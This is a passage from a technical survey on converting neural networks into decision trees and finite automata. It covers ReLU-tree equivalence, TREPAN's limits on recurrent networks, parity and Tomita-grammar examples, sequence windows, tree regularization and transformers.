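Other researchers use the equivalence to train trees. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, designed networks whose output is constant within each region, like a leaf that holds a class. They report that these networks predicted the properties of molecules better than oblique trees trained in other ways. In their design, M units represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so a network with 20 units is far more compact than the equivalent tree, which has about a million leaves.

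*Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (2023) proves a similar equivalence for networks that choose between treatments. *SurvReLU* (2024), which predicts survival times, prunes the tree during training instead of converting a finished network. This approach is closer to what Rudin proposes.

### Networks without ReLUs

Aytekin claims in the abstract that the result holds for "any neural network with any activation function", but this stretches the meaning of "decision tree". Logistic and tanh units have curved activation functions. Aytekin treats a curve as infinitely many straight pieces, so a single unit becomes a node with infinitely many branches. A finite tree with linear formulas in its leaves cannot reproduce a curve exactly. Exact conversion therefore does not work for networks with the logistic hidden units that were common when Craven developed TREPAN, although TREPAN can query such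 networks without difficulty.

A few straight pieces can approximate the curve, but each piece adds a branch. Five ReLUs have 32 patterns, while five units with ten pieces each have 100,000. A curved function at the output is less of a problem because one can apply it after the input reaches a leaf.

Aytekin's derivation also needs a correction for some piecewise linear activation functions. It replaces each activation function with multiplication by the slope of the current piece. This works for ReLU, but where a function levels off at 1, its slope is 0, so the multiplication gives 0 instead of 1. Monke and colleagues add the missing constant.

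Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, don't prevent exact conversion. A layer that computes x + WDx is computing (I + WD)x, where I is the identity matrix, so its output is still linear in x for each activation pattern. Aytekin says the same of popular normalization layers, which rescale activations. This is true of batch normalization, which uses fixed constants after training, but not of layer normalization, common in language models, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

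Aytekin unrolls recurrent networks, as do Monke and colleagues, by writing out a copy of the network for each step of the sequence. The copies form a feedforward network, and the tree tests every hidden unit once per step. The conversion is exact if the units are ReLUs, but recurrent networks often use tanh units, which again require an approximation. Neither paper reports testing the conversion on a recurrent network, and RENTT's software handles only fully connected feedforward ones. The number of steps must also be fixed in advance, so a tree built for ten steps has no tests for an eleventh.

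## Why recurrent networks resist conversion into trees

Most work on rule extraction covers feedforward networks, and researchers who study recurrent networks usually describe them with something other than a tree. The main reason is that recurrent networks process sequences, and a tree is poorly suited to inputs of varying length and to some of the functions that a network can compute on them. The loops in a recurrent network should not themselves be a problem for TREPAN, which does not use a network's connections.

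### How general TREPAN is meant to be

Craven and Shavlik wrote that TREPAN places no requirements on a network's architecture or training. In his thesis, Craven added that the input must be a vector of feature values, a fixed list such as age, sex and cholesterol, and that the output must be one of a set of discrete classes. A network with numerical output also qualifies if its predictions can be converted into classes, as he did with "up" and "down" for the exchange rate. He called these restrictions very weak compared with those of most other methods.

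Both conditions require the answer to depend only on the query, a condition he did not list. TREPAN treats the network as a function, so the same input must always get the same class. A recurrent unit that stays on after the first 1 it reads breaks this condition, because its answer to a 0 depends on whether a 1 came earlier.

Craven concentrated on feedforward networks, so his experiments provide little evidence about recurrent ones. He discusses recurrent networks mainly under related work, where he describes extracting finite automata from them. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads a sequence. He calls extracting automata analogous to extracting rules from non-recurrent networks, which suggests that he saw the two as separate problems.

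Later work often treats rule extraction from feedforward and recurrent networks separately. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) reviews only methods for feedforward networks, and treats the distinction between pedagogical and decompositional methods as specific to them. But *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a survey that uses the same two terms for recurrent networks and adds a "compositional" category for methods that build rules from a whole group of hidden units instead of single ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, note that rules from recurrent networks usually take the form of an automaton.

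This division of the literature shows which methods researchers preferred, not that TREPAN fails on a network with loops. Determining whether it does requires separating the effect of the loops from the effect of the input.

### Four kinds of wiring

| Wiring | How the network produces an answer | Can TREPAN query it? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, no loops | one pass, layer by layer | yes |
| Any connections, no loops | one pass, unit by unit | yes |
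| Loops, with a constant input | repeated updates until the activations stop changing | yes, if the starting state is fixed and the network settles |
| Loops, with a sequence as input | one update for each item | only if the whole sequence fits a fixed list of features |

#### Networks without loops

A network without loops can compute its output in a single pass even if its units are not arranged in strict layers, as when an input connects directly to the output as well as to the hidden units. One can always number the units so that every connection runs from a lower number to a higher one. Computing the activations in that order ensures that each unit's inputs are available before its own activation is computed.

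TREPAN works the same way on both kinds of loop-free network. Decompositional methods can also handle irregular connections, although a method that works layer by layer may need some adjustment. These methods can go through the units in numerical order, replacing each hidden unit with its rule until only the network's inputs remain.

#### What a loop does to rules about units

With a loop, this replacement never finishes. The rule for the unit that stays on after the first 1 is "on if the current input is 1, or if the unit was on before". Replacing "the unit was on before" with the unit's own rule adds a condition on the previous input, but also another reference to whether the unit was on a step earlier. Over three steps, the rule becomes "on if the first, second or third input is 1", and each further step adds another condition.

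Treating each unit as either on or off, as most decompositional methods do, is also riskier in recurrent networks. Suppose a recurrent unit adds 0.1 to its activation for every 1 it reads, and the output turns on when the activation exceeds 0.95, which happens at the tenth 1. If an extraction method rounds the activation to 0 or 1 after every step, it resets each 0.1 to 0 before the unit reads the next 1. The activation then never exceeds 0.1, so under the extracted rules the output would always be off.

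#### Networks that settle

Some networks with loops receive a constant input and update their units repeatedly until the activations stop changing. The final activations give the answer. Such a network takes a fixed list of features and returns one class, so it seems to meet Craven's conditions.

A recurrent network's final output can depend on its starting state as well as its input. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when x + h exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, where x is its constant input and h is its own previous activation. If x is 1, the unit always settles at 1. If x is 0, it stays at its starting value, whether that is 0 or 1.

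The tree therefore depends on what the user does between queries. If the user resets the unit to 0 each time, TREPAN finds that the output is on exactly when x is on. If the user never resets it, the unit stays on after the first query with x on, so nearly all of TREPAN's sample is labeled "on" and the tree may be a single leaf.

Fixing the starting state solves this problem. Craven points out that TREPAN can describe a model in one part of its input space by holding some features constant, and one can hold the starting state constant in the same way. Another option is to make the starting state a feature, so that the exact tree for this unit has one test, 1-of-{x on, start on}.

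A network may also fail to settle. Suppose another unit turns on when x − h exceeds 0.5. With x at 1 and h starting at 0, its activation alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely. The answer is "on" after an odd number of updates and "off" after an even number, so the tree would partly describe when the user chose to stop. A better solution is to add a class for "does not settle". The user still has to limit the number of updates, because a network that has not settled by then may only be slow.

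Some recurrent networks always settle into a stable state. A Hopfield network, for example, does so because its connections are symmetric and its units update one at a time. But it usually has several stable states by design, so the one it reaches still depends on its starting state.

Once the user has fixed the starting state and decided how to handle inputs on which the network doesn't settle, the network gives one class for each list of features. TREPAN can then query it exactly as it would a feedforward network.

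### What changes when the input is a sequence

Sequential data don't necessarily make a network hard to convert into a tree. The exchange-rate network in *Understanding Time-Series Networks* took a fixed list of features for each day, so it did not have to retain anything from one day to the next.

A recurrent network can read sequences of any length, but each test in a decision tree checks a particular feature, such as whether the third item is a 1. That test cannot be applied to a sequence of two items, and most items in a sequence of 50 would have no test. A user can choose a maximum length and mark the unused positions as empty, but the tree then does not cover longer sequences.

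Even at a fixed length, the position of an item may mean very little. Wang and colleagues worked with the Tomita grammars, seven rules for strings of 0s and 1s that researchers often use to test recurrent networks. One of them accepts any string that does not contain 000. In a string of ten bits, 000 could start at any of eight positions, and a tree that tests bits by position has to check for all eight. An automaton only has to count how many 0s it has just read in a row, so it needs four states however long the string is.

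Drawing realistic queries is also harder. By default, TREPAN draws each feature separately, which for text would mean choosing each word regardless of the words around it. Nearly all the resulting sentences would be nonsense, and the extracted tree would mainly describe how the network classifies nonsense. Wang and colleagues describe a related difficulty in tests that try to fool a network. Changing one word was enough to fool a recurrent network that classified sentences by sentiment, but the changed sentence was ungrammatical. They consider it very hard to state the grammatical and semantic constraints that an artificial sentence should meet.

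### The highest possible fidelity without memory

One way to get a fixed list of features is to give the tree only the current item. Suppose the tree tests the current input x, while the network's answer y also depends on earlier inputs. The tree gives the same answer whenever x occurs, so its best choice is the answer that the network gives most often for that x. Its fidelity can therefore be at most

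F_max = Σ_x P(x) · max_y P(y | x)

where P(x) is the probability of the input x, and P(y | x) is the probability that the network answers y when the input is x. Neither a larger tree nor more queries can raise this ceiling.

The ceiling can be low or high. For example, a network could read a string of random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and report after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd (the running parity). From the second bit on, the earlier bits are equally likely to contain an odd or an even number of 1s, whatever the current bit x is. Both answers are therefore equally likely for either value of x, so the ceiling is 50%, no better than guessing.

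Letting the tree test some of the earlier bits doesn't help. A tree that tests the last nine of ten bits still can't exceed 50% accuracy, because the missing bit is random and can reverse the answer. The maximum accuracy is higher when 0s and 1s are not equally common. If only one bit in ten is a 1, a tree that tests only the current bit can reach 90% at the second bit, since the first bit is probably 0. By the tenth bit, its maximum has dropped to about 57%.

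For the unit that stays on after the first 1, the accuracy ceiling rises over time. With evenly balanced bits, it is 75% at the second bit, because the unit is always on when the current bit is 1 and on half the time when it is 0. At the tenth bit, the ceiling is 99.9%. A tree with a single leaf marked "on" also reaches 99.9%, because only one string in 1,024 is all 0s, but that tree doesn't show that the unit responds to 1s.

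#### Resetting the network can hide the problem

Resetting the network's hidden state before every query makes its answers consistent. If each query is a single bit, TREPAN then learns how the network treats the first item of a sequence. For running parity, the resulting tree has one test, "odd if the bit is 1", and 100% fidelity on such queries.

After the first bit of a real sequence, the same tree agrees with the network only half the time. The user would discover this only by measuring fidelity while the network reads whole sequences. If the user doesn't reset the network, the answers at each node remain mixed and TREPAN can't find a test that separates them.

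### When the tree has the whole sequence

Suppose instead that every string has exactly T bits, the tree can test all of them, and the network answers once at the end. The ceiling then disappears because those bits determine the answer, but the tree may have to be enormous.

The standard example is parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose a tree tests one bit at a time, and one path reaches a leaf without testing some bit. Two strings that follow this path and differ only in that bit have opposite parity, so the leaf misclassifies one of them. An exact tree must therefore test every bit on every path, which gives each string its own leaf. For strings of T bits, the tree needs 2^T leaves, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and more than a million for 20.

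A smaller tree does little better than guessing. Craven's limit of 31 internal nodes is just enough for an exact tree on five bits. On ten bits, 31 single-bit tests can isolate at most 24 of the 1,024 strings. The tree classifies those strings and half of the rest correctly, so its fidelity is at most 51.2%.

#### Counting tests and TREPAN's restriction

M-of-n tests can determine the parity of a string of length T by counting its 1s. The tree first tests whether the string has at least one 1. If it does, the next node tests whether there are at least two, and so on up to T. A "no" at any node gives the exact number of 1s, and therefore the parity. This chain needs only T tests and T + 1 leaves.

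TREPAN cannot build this chain of m-of-n tests, because Craven allows each feature to appear in only one such test on any path. Every test in the chain uses all T bits, so the second one is forbidden. TREPAN can combine an m-of-n test with single-bit tests on the same features, but this is not enough to keep the tree small.

The proof is short. Suppose a leaf of an exact parity tree contains two different strings, and pick a bit in which they differ.

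1. No single-bit test on the path can use this bit, because such a test would have sent the two strings down different branches.
2. If no m-of-n test on the path uses it either, changing the bit leads to the same leaf but reverses the parity, so the leaf is wrong about one string.
3. Otherwise, exactly one m-of-n test on the path uses the bit. The test has a condition on the bit, which holds in one of the two strings and fails in the other.
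4. If both strings passed the test, take the string in which the condition fails and change the bit so that it holds. The number of conditions met goes up by one, so the string still passes.
5. If both strings failed the test, take the string in which the condition holds and change the bit so that it fails. The number goes down by one, so the string still fails.
6. In either case, no other test on the path uses the bit, so the changed string reaches the same leaf. Its parity is now the opposite, and the leaf cannot be right about both versions.

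Every leaf of an exact tree therefore holds at most one string, so the tree still needs at least 2^T leaves, even with m-of-n tests.

M-of-n tests can help a tree approximate parity. For ten bits, a single test that labels a string "odd" if it has at least five 1s, and "even" otherwise, agrees with parity on 62.3% of strings. But TREPAN is unlikely to find this test. Any test that leaves out even one bit has zero information gain over all the strings, because the missing bit makes both classes equally common on each branch. TREPAN adds conditions one at a time, so it would be choosing them based on chance differences in its sample until the test included all ten bits.

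#### Why two states are enough

An automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd", to compute the parity of a string of any length. It starts in "even", switches state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

The tree is so much larger because its branches never rejoin. The automaton is in the same state after reading 01 or 10, so it treats the rest of the string identically. A tree has to repeat all the remaining tests below each of the two branches. If branches could rejoin, a diagram would need only one node for the first bit and two for each later bit. For ten bits, that is 19 single-bit tests instead of 1,023.

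### The function matters more than the wiring

Trees can easily answer some questions about bit strings, even though parity is hard for them. For example, a single m-of-n test over all the bits can check whether a string contains at least k ones. An automaton needs k + 1 states for this, because it has to count from 0 to k. The table compares five questions about ten random bits. The second column shows the highest accuracy possible for a tree that tests only the tenth bit. The next two columns show how many internal nodes an exact tree needs when it can test all ten.

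| Question | Ceiling, tenth bit only | Nodes, single-bit tests | Nodes, TREPAN's tests | States in an automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the last bit a 1? | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Is the first bit a 1? | 50% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Is there any 1? | 99.9% | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Are there at least five 1s? | 62.3% | 461 | 1 | 6 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 50% | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |

Without the earlier bits, a tree can't exceed 50% accuracy on either the first-bit question or parity. With them, it can answer the first-bit question with one test, even though a recurrent network has to retain the answer for nine more steps. Retaining information for a long time therefore doesn't make the tree large. Parity is hard because changing any bit reverses the answer, whatever the other bits are.

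Wang and colleagues measure something similar for the Tomita grammars. For each string, they find the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns it into a string of the same length from the other class. They average these numbers within each class and then average the two results. For strings of 14 bits, the figure is 4.00 for the grammar that accepts only strings of 1s and 1.00 for the grammar that requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. They take a lower figure to mean greater complexity.

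This matches the size of the trees for those two grammars. A single test, 14-of-14, describes the first. At any even length, the second is the parity problem, because the number of 0s is even exactly when the number of 1s is. But the measure does not predict tree size in general. The question "is the last bit a 1?" also has an average distance of 1, since changing the last bit always reverses the answer, but its tree has only a single test. Tree size depends on how many different bits can reverse the answer, and the measure only records the nearest change.

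Another of the grammars with a distance of 1.00 accepts a string if the difference between its numbers of 0s and 1s is a multiple of three. Changing any one bit of an accepted string changes this difference by two, so the new string is never accepted. A tree with single-bit tests therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 342 accepted strings of ten bits, while an automaton for the grammar needs three states.

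#### A feedforward network can be just as hard

A feedforward network can compute parity too. For ten bits, it can do this with ten hidden units, where unit k turns on if at least k of the bits are 1. The output unit adds the activations of the odd-numbered hidden units, subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, and turns on if the result exceeds 0.5. With three 1s, units 1, 2 and 3 are on and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the output is on. A fourth 1 also turns on unit 4, which lowers the result to 0 and turns the output off.

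This network has one hidden layer and no loops, and it is smaller than many that Craven used. An exact tree under TREPAN's restriction would still need 1,023 internal nodes. A recurrent network that reads ten bits from a fixed starting state and reports their parity at the end gives the same answer as this network to every query. TREPAN gets only these answers from each network, so it would build the same tree for both if it drew the same inputs.

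The claim that tree extraction works mainly for feedforward networks therefore holds for methods that combine rules about individual units, because a loop interrupts that process. For TREPAN, it is only a rough guide. Feedforward networks always take a fixed list of features and keep nothing between queries, whereas people usually choose recurrent networks for tasks where the input varies in length and earlier items matter. If a user can put everything the answer depends on into a fixed list, the remaining question for either kind of network is whether a small tree can represent the function.

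## Ways to fit a tree to a network that processes sequences

To fit a tree to a recurrent network, a user has to turn sequences of any length into a fixed list of features. The list can contain recent inputs, summaries of the whole sequence, or the network's hidden state. If the network is not yet in use, its developers can also train it so that a small tree can imitate it.

### A window of recent inputs

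The simplest list of features for the tree contains the last w inputs. *Decision Trees That Remember* (Marton and Schneider, 2025) calls this the memory window approach and notes that it works with any learner. If a hospital records 50 measurements of a patient every hour, a 20-hour window has 1,000 features, such as "heart rate three hours ago". Craven's upper bound on TREPAN's search time grows with the cube of the number of features, so it is 8,000 times higher for 1,000 features than for 50. But m-of-n tests suit windows well, because a single test can check whether a patient's heart rate was above 100 in at least five of the last 20 hours.

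The tree cannot use inputs older than the window. One of Marton and Schneider's test tasks shows why this can be a problem. Each sequence starts with a number between −0.5 and 0.5, followed by five values close to zero and then a trigger value of 1. The correct output is 0 until the trigger arrives, and then the sign of the first number. Marton and Schneider trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on this task, and it got every output right.

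Suppose someone fits a tree to this LSTM using the last six inputs. When the trigger arrives, the first number has just dropped out of the window, so the tree can do no better than chance at predicting its sign. It can still match the other six outputs in each sequence, so its overall fidelity is 6.5/7, or 92.9%. Marton and Schneider measured 93.0% accuracy for a baseline that always chose the most likely output at each step. The user will see the failure clearly only by measuring fidelity at the trigger alone, where it is 50%.

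A user can also test a window length w before fitting any tree, by comparing the network's answers to pairs of sequences that have the same last w inputs but different earlier ones. If the answers differ, no tree that uses only the last w inputs can match both. Suppose there are two classes and the answers differ for a share D of the pairs. For a given set of last w inputs, let p be the share of earlier histories after which the network answers "yes". The best tree gives the more common answer, so its error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Two histories lead to different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), and the error rate always lies between half that probability and all of it. Averaged over all possible last w inputs, the best tree disagrees with the network on between D/2 and D of the inputs. If 10% of pairs differ, the highest possible fidelity is between 90% and 95%.

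Exact matches are rare when the inputs are continuous measurements. The user can then attach the last w inputs of one sequence to the beginning of another, but this is useful only if the combined sequence is realistic.

A window can cover a whole sequence if the sequence is short. The exact tree that Monke and colleagues derive for a recurrent network uses such a window, but for a network with 50 hidden units and sequences of 20 steps, the tree would have 1,000 levels of tests.

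#### Adding earlier answers

The window can also include the network's earlier outputs. This solves the running-parity problem, because the number of 1s so far is odd exactly when the current bit differs from the previous output (1 for odd, 0 for even). A tree with three internal nodes can make this comparison for a string of any length.

However, if the tree runs without the network, it has to use its own earlier answers, and its mistakes can persist. Suppose a less accurate tree makes a random mistake on 1% of steps. In running parity, each mistake reverses every later answer until the next mistake. After 50 steps, the tree agrees with the network 68% of the time. A user who supplies the network's earlier answers during testing would measure 99% agreement and miss the problem.

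Earlier outputs also don't help when they contain no information about earlier inputs. In the trigger task, every output before the trigger is 0, regardless of the first number.

### Drawing realistic sequences

If the tree's input is a window of hourly readings, TREPAN's default sampler would draw each hour's heart rate separately, so an artificial patient's heart rate could go from 60 to 150 and back within two hours.

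For example, a ventilator might be on half the time and have a 5% chance of being switched on or off between one hour and the next. It would then change state at most twice in about 93% of real 20-hour windows. If the sampler draws each hour independently, only about one window in 2,700 has so few changes, so nearly all of TREPAN's queries would describe ventilators that are switched on and off repeatedly.

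Recorded sequences avoid this problem, even if they are unlabelled. The network should process each sequence from the beginning, not just the window, so that its hidden state is the same as it would be in use. If the user resets the network and submits only the last 20 hours, the tree will describe how the network handles patients who have just arrived.

When there are too few recordings, the user can generate sequences one step at a time. For the ventilator, a generator would keep the previous setting with 95% probability. A hidden Markov model can represent longer patterns. It assumes that an unobserved state, such as "stable" or "deteriorating", changes from step to step and determines how likely each measurement is. For text, a language model can continue the opening of a real document.

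Drawing inputs for a particular node is harder with these generators. A test may concern the heart rate 12 hours ago, and fixing that value changes which values are plausible before and after it. Rejection sampling still works on whole sequences, but if one in 1,000 reaches the node, getting 10,000 inputs requires generating 10 million sequences. It takes less computation to start with recorded sequences that reach the node and regenerate part of each one, discarding any that no longer reach it. These inputs are less varied because each keeps part of a recording.

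Two 20-hour windows that start an hour apart share 19 hours of data, so a tree can score well on a fidelity test if the test windows are nearly identical to ones used to grow it. The user should therefore hold out whole patients, not individual windows.

### Summary features

A user can shorten the list by replacing the individual readings with summaries, such as the average, the trend, the latest value and the number of readings above a limit. With three summaries for each of 50 measurements, the tree has 150 features instead of 1,000. Summaries can also cover the patient's whole stay, and they are often closer to how a doctor would describe the case.

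Li and colleagues note that typical decision trees need tabular data or features designed by hand. The exchange-rate network that Craven studied already used such features, including recent movements of the rate, so he could give TREPAN the same ones. A network that takes raw measurements as input has no such features, so the user has to guess which summaries of the measurements affect its output.

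A poorly chosen summary can leave out the information the network uses. For example, temperatures of 37, 38 and 39 degrees have the same average as 39, 38 and 37. If the network predicts an infection only when the temperature is rising, a tree that uses only averages can't tell these patients apart. Adding the trend solves this case, but the summaries may still miss other patterns. As with windows, if two sequences have the same summaries but the network gives different answers, the tree needs another feature.

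Summaries also complicate TREPAN's queries. The network can't take an average and a trend as input, so the user has to generate a complete sequence and calculate its summaries. If TREPAN drew each summary separately, it could produce impossible combinations, such as a patient whose lowest temperature is above their average. Even when the values are consistent, many sequences may fit them, and the network may give those sequences different outputs. TREPAN would then apply the output for whichever sequence the user generated to all of them.

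### The hidden state as an input

A tree that takes the current input and the previous hidden state as features has all the information that determines the network's answer. With 50 measurements and 100 hidden units, the tree has 150 features, however long the sequence is.

The drawback is that the tree contains tests such as "hidden unit 17 is above 0.23", which mean nothing to a doctor. Li and colleagues report that newer tree models that use a network's internal activations as features also perform better but are harder to interpret. The problem is especially clear when the tree uses the hidden state after the current input, because many networks compute their output from a weighted sum of that state. A tree with one weighted-sum test could then match every answer without explaining how the network reached it.

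To make the tests readable, the user has to find out what they correspond to. For example, the user can fit a second tree that predicts whether unit 17 is above 0.23 from known facts about the patients. If "fever in the last 12 hours" predicts this in 95% of cases, it can replace the original test, but the user then has to measure the main tree's fidelity again. If the network uses distributed representations, there may be no good description of any single unit.

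A tree full of unreadable tests may match the network perfectly, so measuring fidelity can't reveal this kind of failure. Detecting it requires checking whether people can explain the tests or use them to predict the network's answers. The hidden states should also come from running the network on realistic sequences, because drawing each unit's value separately would produce states the network never reaches.

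This kind of tree explains the answer but not how the network reached its hidden state, and the user still needs the network to compute the next state. Grouping similar hidden states into the states of a finite automaton addresses both problems.

#### Trees with their own memory

Marton and Schneider developed ReMeDe, a tree that maintains a memory of its own. Its tests can use either the current input or a memory value, and each leaf gives both an output and a rule for updating the memory:

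m_t = m_(t−1) + g · tanh(W x_t)

Here m_t is the memory after step t, x_t is the input, and W contains weights stored at the leaf. The value of g is 0 or 1, so a leaf can leave the memory unchanged. Training adjusts the whole tree by gradient descent, working backwards through the steps of each sequence.

For the trigger task, one such tree learned to use a single memory value that starts at 0. While this value is between −0.23 and 0.13, the tree adds tanh(37.63x) to it, where x is the current input. A first number of 0.1 therefore raises the memory to almost 1, and −0.1 lowers it to almost −1. The memory is then outside the range, so later inputs don't change it. When the trigger arrives, the tree outputs −1 if the memory is below −0.23 and 1 otherwise.

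ReMeDe trees and the LSTM both reached 100% accuracy on five artificial tasks. The trees had 20 to 23 nodes on four of the tasks and about 44 on the fifth, counting leaves. But the delays in the first four tasks were at most seven steps, so a window of ten inputs would have included the first number. Marton and Schneider did not compare their trees with window-based ones, arguing that they could always make the delay longer than the window.

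*Decision Trees That Remember* trains its trees on the correct outputs rather than on a network's answers. Switching to the network's answers would be a small change, but the experiments don't show how faithfully the resulting tree would imitate the network. The paper is also early work in a small field. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) still describes recurrent decision trees as apparently unexplored.

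### Training the network to suit a tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, changed the network instead of the tree. Two networks can be equally accurate even if one is much easier to imitate, so they added a term to the training objective that favours the easier one. They called this tree regularization. The network's weights W minimize

Σ_n Σ_t loss(y_nt, ŷ_nt) + λ · Ω(W)

where y_nt is the correct output for sequence n at step t, ŷ_nt is the network's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω. To calculate the penalty, they run the network on a set of training inputs, fit a decision tree to its yes-or-no answers, and count how many tests an input passes through on average.

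For Craven's five-input unit, the tree with single-feature tests has six internal nodes. Half the inputs reach a leaf after one test, a quarter after three and a quarter after four, so the average path length is 2.25. Wu and colleagues preferred average path length to the number of nodes because it reflects the work of following one prediction by hand. It is less useful to someone who wants to read the whole tree, since rarely used branches can make a tree very large while barely changing the average.

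#### Making the penalty differentiable

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the objective. But a small change usually leaves the fitted tree exactly as it was, and occasionally changes it abruptly, so the path length has no useful gradient.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. It has one hidden layer of 25 units and minimizes

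Σ_j (Ω(W_j) − Ω̂(W_j))²

plus a small penalty on its own weights. Each W_j is a complete set of weights for the main network, Ω(W_j) is the path length of the tree fitted to that network, and Ω̂(W_j) is the estimate. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it in place of the true value.

The estimator has few training examples relative to the number of weights in the network. Wu and colleagues typically used 100 examples on real data, while their largest network for one medical task had 41,400 weights. They added examples from randomly generated weights and from networks trained without the penalty. They also regularly retrained the estimator on recent examples, so it only had to be accurate near the current weights. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024), which applies the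 same idea to power grids, warns that too few examples lead to inaccurate estimates of the tree's depth.

The extra computation was modest because the estimator was retrained only once every 25 passes through the training set. On speech data, a pass that included retraining took 3,977 seconds, but the average pass took 2,191 seconds, compared with 2,116 seconds with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

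#### Results on medical and speech data

Wu and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network that learns how much of its old hidden state to keep at each step.

| Data | Sequences | Inputs per step | Average steps | Fidelity of the trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100 | 14 | 50 | 88% |
| Sepsis patients in intensive care | 11,786 | 35 | 15 | 81–93% |
| HIV patients | 53,236 | 40 | 14 | 84–93% |
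| Recorded speech | 6,303 | 26 | 614 | 85% |

The medical data show a range because each of their several outcomes has its own tree. The lowest figure, 81%, is for predicting death in hospital. The fidelity figures come without the share of cases that have the most common answer, so it is unclear how much the trees improve on a single leaf that always gives that answer.

They measured how well the networks predicted outcomes by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows some of their sepsis results. The path lengths are totals for five trees, one per outcome.

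| Model | Path length | AUC, death in hospital | AUC, ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained on the data | 76.2 | 0.702 | 0.851 |
| GRU, 100 units, no penalty | 94.2 | 0.733 | 0.878 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 70 | 61.0 | 0.736 | 0.881 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 48.2 | 0.723 | 0.834 |
| GRU, 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 26.1 | 0.655 | 0.675 |
| GRU, 5 units, no penalty | 45.4 | 0.736 | 0.880 |

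A moderate penalty shortened the paths by a third without making the predictions worse. Using a smaller network may be a simpler approach. The network in the last row, with only five hidden units and no penalty, had shorter paths than the large network with λ = 2,000 and predicted all five outcomes better.

The penalty was more useful on the artificial data when the trees had to be very small. A 20-unit network trained with a strong penalty reached an AUC of 0.906 with an average path of 9.1 tests. Without the penalty, a five-unit network reached 0.948 with an average path of 26.3 tests, and a one-unit network reached 0.650 with an average path of 1.9 tests.

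Wu and colleagues showed the sepsis trees to a clinical expert. He found the tree for ventilation sensible because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it. This led the team to consider whether the data lacked an important variable.

#### What happens to the network's memory

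Wu and colleagues fitted the trees to the input data and the network's predictions, and the tests they describe don't refer to earlier time steps. If the trees used only the current step's inputs, the penalty would also discourage the network from using its memory. When the network gave different predictions for the same current input, the tree's training labels would be inconsistent, and the tree might add tests to fit them. The network could shorten the tree's paths by relying less on the past. Some of the HIV features, such as the number of earlier treatments, already summarize the patient's history, so a tree could use that information without a window.

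Developers could avoid this by giving the tree a window of recent inputs or summary features. They could then check whether the trained network still uses its memory by comparing its answers to sequences with the same current input but different histories.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) proposes a separate tree for each region that experts define in advance, for cases where one small tree makes the network too inaccurate. For example, an intensive care unit could have one tree for surgical patients and another for everyone else. The 2017 paper also offers the option of letting a hidden Markov model make the basic prediction and using a GRU only to correct it. For ventilation, this combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, compared with 60 for a GRU alone. However, the tree describes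 only the correction, so the reader also has to understand the hidden Markov model.

Craven's objection to methods that control the training applies here as well, so tree regularization can't explain a network that a hospital already uses.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, process all the items in a sequence together, without a recurrent loop. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at each position combine information from other positions. Fitting a tree to a transformer is difficult for much the same reasons as fitting one to a recurrent network, since the input still varies in length and the answer can depend on any part of it.

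With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a limit of 1,000 positions, a list that records which word is at each position has 50 million on-off features. Position is also a poor guide to a word's role, because adding one word to the beginning of a text moves every other word along by one, and a test for "not" in fifth place no longer finds it. A window of recent words can still leave out something the answer depends on, such as an instruction at the start of the text.

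A tree that tests word counts doesn't need to track the position of each word, but it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Word counts would be enough for a transformer that received no information about position, let every position attend to every other, and averaged the results, because its answer wouldn't depend on word order. Practical transformers usually receive information about word order.

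Using internal activations as the tree's inputs is no easier. A recurrent network summarizes the past in a hidden state of fixed size, but a transformer uses activations from every earlier position, so the number of inputs grows with the text. The tree could use only the activations at the last position, from which a language model predicts the next word, but these are as hard to interpret as a recurrent network's hidden state.

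Ozaki and colleagues avoided these problems with BERT, a transformer, by using a single sentence pattern in which only a few details varied. They point out that this requires approximating only part of the language model, and that approximating all of it may not be computationally feasible.

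## Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Unlike a tree, a finite automaton uses its states as memory, so it can describe how a recurrent network's memory changes as well as what the network outputs. A tree fitted to hidden states describes only the outputs.

### What a finite automaton is

A deterministic finite automaton consists of:

- an alphabet, which is the set of symbols it can read
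- a finite set of states
- a start state
- a set of accepting states
- a transition table, which gives exactly one next state for each combination of state and symbol

The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. It answers "yes" if it is in an accepting state at the end and "no" otherwise. This automaton answers whether a string contains an odd number of 1s:

| Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
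|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd | no |
| odd | odd | even | yes |

On the string 1101, the automaton moves from "even" to "odd", back to "even", stays there for the 0, and ends in "odd". The answer is "yes" because the string has three 1s.

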